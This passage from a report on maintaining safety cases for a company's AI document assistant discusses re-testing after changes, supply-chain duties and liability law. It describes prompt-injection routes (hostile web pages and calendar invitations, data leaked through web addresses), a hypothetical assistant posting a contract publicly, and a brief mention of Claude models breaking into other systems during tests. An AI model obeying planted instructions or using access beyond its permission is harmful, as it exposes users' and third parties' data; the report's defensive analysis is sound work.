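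The repair is also a change, so the engineer goes through the steps again. The address filter is new software and needs its own tests. P5 matters more than before, because outsiders can now influence the answers and the employee is the last check on those answers. The company had never measured how carefully employees read them, which was easier to accept when only colleagues wrote the documents.

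| Evidence or assumption | Decision | Reason or replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Storage settings (P4) | Keep | The reader saves nothing between sessions |
| Search tool's permissions (P3) | Keep | The reader doesn't alter them |
| Test report (P1) | Rerun with the reader available | In experiments by Nawal and colleagues, even pages that warned against harm weakened refusals |
| List of tools (P3) | Replace | A new list, and attempts to get forbidden addresses past the filter |
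| Employees wrote everything (P2) | Replace | Tests with hostile pages |
| Employees check the answers (P5) | Replace | A count of how many planted errors they catch |

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Engineers can follow only the links that somebody drew. Suppose everyone assumed the assistant's answers would be short, because the search tool returns only a few passages. Once the reader is added, employees start asking for comparisons of ten competitors, and the answers run to several pages. P5 depends on people being willing to read the whole answer, but no box in the diagram mentions length, so an engineer could complete the trace correctly and still miss the problem.

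Kelly and McDermid found that many safety cases leave some assumptions implicit. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, give the Ariane 5 explosion as an example. Engineers seem to have assumed that software from Ariane 4 would also work on Ariane 5, so they concentrated on more complex parts.

### Finding fragile parts in advance

A company can also look for weak points before anything changes. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat start from a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard. They calculate how much more often each component could fail before the system missed its safety target.

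Their example is a hypothetical aircraft braking system. The chance of a computer fault that loses the braking commands must stay below 33 in a million per flight and is estimated at 1.5 in a million. A monitor that sometimes reports a fault by mistake could do so about 40 times as often before the system missed this target. The electronics in either of two duplicate channels could fail more than 900 times as often, because the other channel would take over. The monitor therefore has less margin, even though it fails far less often than the electronics.

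For each fragile component, the engineers write a contract that states the highest failure rate the argument can tolerate. If the component stays within that limit after a change, they only update its failure rate. Otherwise, they use the broken contract to find the claims they need to reopen. The original calculation allows only one component to get worse at a time, so a later version divides the margin among several components.

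In the document assistant, P3 is the fragile premise. If only P2 fails, a planted instruction has no direct way to send a document out, but if only P3 fails, the assistant can leak a code name in a web address even without an attacker. The company should therefore put its strongest controls around P3.

This is harder to put numbers on. Jaradat and Bate, in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, concede that the method is less useful for software because software failure probabilities are difficult to quantify. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, proposes comparing the limits with data from the running system. For P5, the company could reopen the premise whenever employees catch fewer than 90% of planted errors.

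### Three strategies for frequent changes

A full trace for every small update would take too long, so the company needs a rule for deciding how much to re-assess.

| Strategy | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retest every new configuration | High for every change | Changes that nobody reports, and harms that no test looks for |
| Assure a range of tools and permissions in advance | High at first, then low inside the range | Combinations that nobody tried, and properties that nobody thought to limit |
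| Class changes by their effects | Low for most changes | Hidden effects, changes in wording, and small changes that add up |

The cost of retesting depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that running 50 test scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 a run. If ten integrations each changed once a week, retesting everything after each change would cost at least $13 million a year. But runs in the paper's own experiments cost about three cents each, which would reduce the yearly total to about $78,000. Retesting everything may be affordable for a simple document assistant and too expensive for an agent that works for hours.

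The second strategy follows Kelly's "blueprint" idea of arguing for a class of configurations, such as the assistant with up to five internal, read-only connectors. The web-page reader is outside this class because it isn't internal. The strategy works well as long as software enforces the limits and the model stays the same.

The third strategy is to classify a change by whether it lets the assistant read or write, whether it reaches outside the company, and whether anyone can undo the result. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar approach for robots, with targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation of the system when a change affects its physical authority or exposure to hazards. Adding an internal source to the assistant might need a few tests, while letting it send email would need a full re-assessment.

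Someone who classed the web-page reader as "read-only" would overlook the address it sends out. A revision to a skill's wording can also change what an agent does without giving it any new power. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) examined 2,608 pairs of first and last versions of skills and found that 55% of revisions changed a rule or procedure. In tests of 16 open models, adding a rule increased average compliance with it. Small changes can also combine into an unsafe set, so the company has to class the resulting configuration as well as the change.

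The company could use all three strategies. It could classify each change by its effects, approve routine additions within a tested range, and run the full set of tests when the model changes.

### What the inventory has to record

The company needs a different inventory for each strategy. Retesting configurations requires the exact version of the model, scaffold, prompts, skills and tool descriptions, along with the permissions, memory settings and approval rules. Using a permitted range requires the limits and the current settings to compare with them. Classifying changes by effect requires knowing what each tool reads, who can write that material, what the tool can change, where it sends requests and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

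Jaradat and colleagues suggest attaching a list of inputs and their versions to every item of evidence. The assistant's test report might list model version 4, search tool version 2 and system prompt version 7. If the search tool moves to version 3, software can flag the report as out of date. The software can also follow indirect links, such as from the test report to a risk estimate that uses its results.

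The check only compares versions of inputs already on the list, so it wouldn't flag the report when the company added the web-page reader. The listed inputs should therefore include the version of the whole tool list. The check would still miss changes a supplier makes to a remote server without changing its version number.

### Letting software approve changes

Safety cases traditionally assume that the system is fairly stable and that people manage changes to it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI systems can change too quickly for people to keep the argument up to date by hand.

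*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI-26) proposes automating much of this work. Each safety claim becomes a machine-readable record with a measured value, a link to the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. When a component changes, software rechecks only the claims that depend on it and reuses saved results for the rest. The software then allows or blocks the release according to a written policy.

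Zhao's example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95, and its owner adds 2,000 with a score of 0.80. Instead of testing the new collection, the software calculates a weighted average:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92.

This is a reasonable estimate for the collection but could be a poor one for the chatbot's answers. If 60% of questions drew on the new documents, the average for the material used in the answers would be 0.86. A single document containing a hidden instruction would barely change either figure.

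Zhao also suggests taking the lower score as a cautious rule when combining two models. That isn't cautious enough for tools, because safe parts can form an unsafe combination.

After release, the software in Zhao's example checks a sample of the chatbot's answers. When the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, it alerts the engineers and restores the previous version. But Zhao says the likely cause is that users have started asking about topics the documents don't cover well. The previous version probably wouldn't answer those questions any better.

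The example is a proof of concept, and Zhao accepts that a human expert must sign off some judgements. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly uses automation for low-impact claims and manual review for high-stakes ones. It gives each reopened claim an estimated cost and a plan for renewing its evidence. For the document assistant, software could safely renew the evidence for P4 by checking the storage settings, but a person should decide whether the tests with hostile pages are good enough.

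### Choosing which tests to rerun

Regression tests check whether something that used to work has got worse. In ordinary software, a program can select which tests to rerun by finding the code an edit could affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that this doesn't work directly for a retrained model, because the change in its behaviour doesn't appear in a map of code dependencies. A new tool description causes much the same problem, since it might change how the model uses the tool on any request.

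In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) select tests by behaviour instead. They group tests on which an agent works in similar ways and gets similar results. After a change, they run a few tests from each group, look for differences in how the agent works, and start with the groups that seem most likely to have got worse. This found affected groups sooner than a random order did. They evaluated the method on prompt and model changes in agents that fix software bugs, so it may not work as well for new tools.

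A simpler approach is to rerun a fixed set of important tests after certain changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes to the model, prompt templates, search ranking and document collection as triggers. A company that followed this list literally might run no tests when it added the web-page reader. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) is safer because it includes new and changed tools.

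Recorded runs can reduce this work. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to replay a run with one component changed and everything else held fixed, so a developer can check whether a repair works. This is useful after an incident, but recordings made before the company added the reader can't show when the model would choose to use it.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Since an agent can behave differently each time, one run per test isn't enough. Bhardwaj therefore allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time, 90 successes in 100 runs are inconclusive at 95% confidence, while 180 in 200 are a pass.

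Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calculates that a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs will be absent from about 95% of 50-run sets. No number of runs can rule out a very small increase in how often a failure happens, so the company has to choose the smallest increase it wants to detect.

Suppose the old assistant gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 runs, and the company wants to know whether the web-page reader has doubled that rate. Let *p* be the old rate and *q* the new one. If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, Bhardwaj's formula gives the number of runs needed for each version:

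*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)².

With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.002, *n* is about 25,650 runs per version, or 51,300 in total. That would cost about $1,500 at three cents a run and over $250,000 at $5. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 1.8 million runs of each version.

By the same formula, detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version, so the 100 runs in Bhardwaj's cost estimate may be too few even for common failures.

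After a change, old test results may also support a weaker claim. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. Switching on memory could let the agent keep its progress, and so greatly reduce the number of attempts the same results cover. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

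All these calculations concern failures that testers know how to recognise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. Testers can check the limit after every run and stop when it is low enough. The basic method assumes that the test tasks match those in deployment, and an extension allows for known differences. With the web-page reader, employees would bring new kinds of tasks and the assistant could fail in new ways, so the company would have to start the count again.

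## How developers, platforms, suppliers and deployers divide the re-assessment

Tracing a change through a safety case and rerunning the tests requires information that is split between several organisations. If each re-assesses only its own part, a premise that depends on two parts may go unchecked.

### What each party can see, change and test

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
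| Developer | How it trained the model, its own test results, and use of its own products | The model and the safeguards trained into it | The model with many kinds of tools, but not a customer's private ones |
| Platform operator | Tool definitions, and which connectors each customer has switched on | Default settings, and whether an integration is available at all | Integrations in its own scaffold, including common combinations |
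| Integration supplier | Its own code and the requests that reach its server | What its tools do, what they return and how it describes them | Its tools alone or with a few popular assistants |
| Deployer | Its documents, its staff and the configuration in use | Permissions, approval rules and the choice of integrations | The whole assistant, mostly from the outside |

The party that notices a problem often can't fix it. If a search tool returns an error message as an ordinary result, an employee may notice the wrong answer, but only the supplier can repair the tool. The developer could train the model to be more careful with such messages, but it may never hear about the problem.

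Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe this as a general feature of AI supply chains. Each party usually sees and controls only its own components, so typically nobody can observe all of them together.

Their example is a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
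3. An outside service classifies the situation as a mental health crisis.
4. A model writes a response based on a crisis plan.
5. The employee, who was only having a stressful day, becomes the subject of a formal report.

An evaluation of the model alone would miss this, because it would include neither the database nor the outside service. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the unwanted report but not which component caused it, so the company wouldn't know whom to ask to fix it. Publishing the model's weights would help only a little, since the software around the model could still be secret.

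Neumann and Singh's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such failures happen. But one organisation's premise has depended on another's settings in real cases. When Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic was relying on an outside partner to keep those tests offline.

Agents that choose their own tools make the re-assessment even harder to divide. Neumann and Singh point out that an agent might search for a suitable online service and pick one while it works. The company can't have vetted that supplier or asked it to announce changes. An approved list of tools, enforced by software, avoids this problem but makes the agent less flexible.

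### Premises that nobody owns

Kelly warned in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that when several teams each write part of a safety case, one team can easily assume that another is dealing with a safety objective while the other assumes the reverse. If nobody notices, the safety case is incomplete even though every team has finished its work.

Britain's railways had to manage this risk. Under regulations from 2000, the companies that ran the track, the trains and the stations each submitted a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive. The train companies inevitably made assumptions about the track, and the station companies about the trains. These separate documents only implied a safety case for a passenger's whole journey.

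The document assistant could lose several premises in the same way:

- **Stored notes are safe to reuse.** The platform operator stores the notes but doesn't know which of them are true. The company could judge that, but it may never look at them.
- **A reworded tool description leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.** The supplier tests the tool, the platform operator scans the new wording, and the developer tested the model with different descriptions. None of them has tested this model with this wording.
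- **The connectors are safe together.** The directory reviews each connector separately, and two departments may have asked for them in different months.
- **Somebody will catch a wrong answer.** The developer may assume that employees read carefully, while the company's managers assume that the developer's safeguards catch most mistakes.

Kelly's separate argument module for interactions would cover the third gap. At this company, the deployer is best placed to own that module because it knows every tool in use, including any that its employees built. The company can name an owner for each of the other premises and treat any marked "shared" as unassigned until the parties agree who does what.

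Two parties may then check the same thing. Kelly considers this inefficient rather than unsafe, so a company that isn't sure who is responsible for a premise should check it, even if that might duplicate another party's work.

Kelly also warns that formal boundaries, such as contracts between organisations, can hinder efficient safety solutions. Suppose a contract makes the company solely responsible for leaks through web addresses. The cheapest protection might be a filter that the platform operator builds once for all its customers, but the contract gives the operator little reason to build it.

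### How carmakers and their suppliers divide the work

Carmakers often hire outside suppliers to develop parts, and ISO 26262 requires the two to write a development interface agreement that sets out who does which safety activity. The supplier makes this agreement with a known customer, whereas a supplier designing a part without one relies on assumptions of use.

According to a presentation by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, the agreement has to include:

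- a safety manager on each side
- the activities that the customer and the supplier will each carry out
- the documents and information they will exchange
- the departments or people responsible for each activity
- the safety targets
- the supporting processes and tools, including those the two sides use to coordinate

The standard doesn't prescribe who does which activity. A presentation from Automotive SPIN (2021), an Italian forum on car software, notes that the supplier could do even the hazard analysis. In the presentation's view, this freedom follows almost naturally from safety being a property of the whole system. The standard couldn't specify in advance which party would be best placed to do each task.

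The arrangement also continues after delivery. ISO's contents page for the relevant part of the standard lists an agreement for production, operation, service and decommissioning. Such an agreement would be especially useful for an AI connector, because its supplier may change it every week.

The VDA, the German car industry's association, has a related template for cybersecurity in which each row is a piece of work marked S for supplier, C for customer or both. To protect confidential details, the customer gets a summary of the cybersecurity case and can read the full version at the supplier's premises. An AI developer could do the same with its test results, providing a summary and letting large customers or their auditors read the rest on site.

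An agreement like this can end up as just a table of who delivers which document. For an AI system, it would also have to specify what happens after a change. For example, the calendar connector's supplier might promise 14 days' notice before the connector returns any new kind of text, and the company might promise to report any hostile invitation that gets past its safeguards.

The main difficulty is bargaining power. A carmaker can insist on conditions because it buys parts in large numbers, but a small company usually accepts an AI developer's standard terms. Separate agreements would also multiply quickly, since 1,000 companies using ten integrations each would need 10,000 agreements with suppliers. If a platform operator made one standard agreement with each company and one with each of 200 suppliers, 1,200 would be enough. The platform's terms could then include the 14 days' notice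 for everybody.

### What European law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act already requires developers to pass some of this information down the supply chain. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare and update documentation for companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. The documentation covers the model's capabilities and limitations and how it can interact with outside software. A company that builds its own assistant can use this documentation to check some of the developer's assumptions of use, but a company that buys a finished assistant depends on what the seller passes on.

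The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

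Deployers also need to tell developers about changes. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, new tools and integrations can undermine a developer's assessment. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code agree to update their reports to the AI Office when such changes are material. A developer can do this for its own products, but it may not know that a customer has connected the model to a public forum.

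Article 25 of the Act comes closest to the carmakers' agreement. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The EU has postponed this duty along with the other rules for high-risk systems. Cooley, a law firm, says the amending regulation, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply to systems on the Act's main list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

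The document assistant probably isn't high-risk, because searching internal documents isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If the company used it to rank job applicants, the stricter rules would apply once those rules take effect. So for most office assistants, the company has to ask for a written agreement itself.

The AI companies' policies also leave deployers to test their own configurations, because Anthropic's alignment tests and Google's triggers for a new assessment focus on the model, and OpenAI doesn't review private plugins.

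### Who would pay for harm to others

Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, so they also affect who has a financial reason to test beforehand. The most ambitious US federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, and says states could adopt stronger protections.

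A later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

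Suppose a hidden instruction in a supplier's email makes the document assistant post a customer's contract on the public forum. The customer is a third party, so under a rule like this the developer could have to pay, even though the company chose the dangerous combination of connectors. That would give the developer a strong reason to help platforms block such combinations, but the company would have less reason to be careful unless it was liable too. These incentives therefore depend heavily on how the final law treats a deployer that contributed to the harm.

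Other proposals divide liability differently. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. The Independent reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would instead protect developers that disclose how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI would stay responsible for errors in their work.

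The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written a model bill that allows joint and several liability along the supply chain, so a victim can collect the full amount from any one responsible party, which must then recover the others' shares. Suppose the forum post costs the customer $100,000, and a court holds the company 50% responsible, the developer 30% and the connector's supplier 20%. If the supplier is a hobbyist with no money, the customer can still collect all $100,000 from the company or the developer. This protects victims, but the company or developer could end up paying for harm caused by a connector it had no way to inspect.

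The same bill treats the developer as the product's manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the model. Adding a connector probably wouldn't count as a substantial alteration.

Europe has no special AI liability law to settle these questions, since the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls for such a law and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain.

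### Where the main duty should fall

Supporters of a duty on developers point out that only the developer can change the model, and that one improvement protects every customer. In a summary of a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, would encourage developers to make models safe before release. The bill would also void contracts that force customers to cover the developer's liability. Without such a rule, a developer could use its standard terms to pass the cost to its customers.

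A developer can't re-assess a configuration it doesn't know about. It could insist on approving every new tool, but that would be slow and would give it a detailed view of its customers' businesses. It could also forbid most tools, including useful ones. Strict liability makes more sense for severe harms that a better model could prevent in many configurations. The Institute for Law & AI recommends strict liability for developers and some deployers in cases such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

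There are good reasons to leave the final decision with the deployer. It knows its own tools, documents and staff, it benefits from each new connector, and it can refuse the connector, switch off memory or bring back manual approval the same afternoon. But a ten-person firm can't read a remote server's code or run 50,000 tests. If the law gave such a firm the whole duty to re-assess, the firm might sign a form saying it had re-assessed the assistant and change nothing.

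Platform operators may be able to do more than they do now. An operator can see which connectors a customer has switched on, so its software could check the combination automatically and warn the administrator before they add the connector that completes an unsafe set.

However, a platform operator usually wants people to install more integrations, and it may also be the developer whose model is being tested. The operator may not see tools that a customer runs outside the platform.

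The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has asked whether responsibility should depend on each party's ability to identify and reduce risks. This seems to be the right principle for re-assessment. The deployer should make the final decision about its own configuration, because the safety claim is about that configuration. The other parties should have to supply what the deployer can't find out alone, such as the developer's test results, the platform operator's plans for default settings, and the supplier's changes to a live server.

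This division works only if the deployer can refuse a change in practice. If a platform operator announces a new default on Monday and switches it on that evening, the deployer has no time to test it. It would be safer to keep the old setting until the deployer accepts the new one, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

### Dividing the work for the document assistant

The company names one employee as the owner of the safety case. The owner doesn't have to run every test but must approve any change that makes a premise false. The company also blocks employees from adding connectors or granting standing approvals themselves, because the owner can't rule on a change that nobody reports.

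The table assigns the work for four changes: the web-page reader, the calendar and email connector, memory between sessions, and letting the assistant act without approval for each step. For the first two, "later changes" means changes to the tool after the company approves it.

| Change | Who notices | Who tests | Who decides | Who informs whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-page reader | The company's administrator, who switches it on; the platform operator for later changes | The platform operator tests the address filter; the company tests the assistant with hostile pages | The safety case owner | The developer gives the company its prompt injection results; the platform operator announces later changes |
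| Calendar and email connector | The administrator at installation; the supplier for later changes | The platform operator checks the tool labels; the company tests the login permissions and hostile invitations | The safety case owner; the platform operator can also suspend the connector | The supplier tells the platform operator and the company before the connector returns anything new |
| Memory between sessions | The platform operator, which offers the feature | The developer tests the model with old and hostile notes; the company inspects what its assistant stores | The safety case owner, with memory off until then | The platform operator announces any new default; the company reports harmful notes to the platform operator and the developer |
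| Fewer approvals | The administrator, from a daily check of approval settings | The company measures how many planted errors employees catch; the platform operator measures what its automated reviewer misses | The safety case owner, not the employee who wants fewer prompts | The platform operator gives the company its miss rates; the company tells employees which actions nobody will review |
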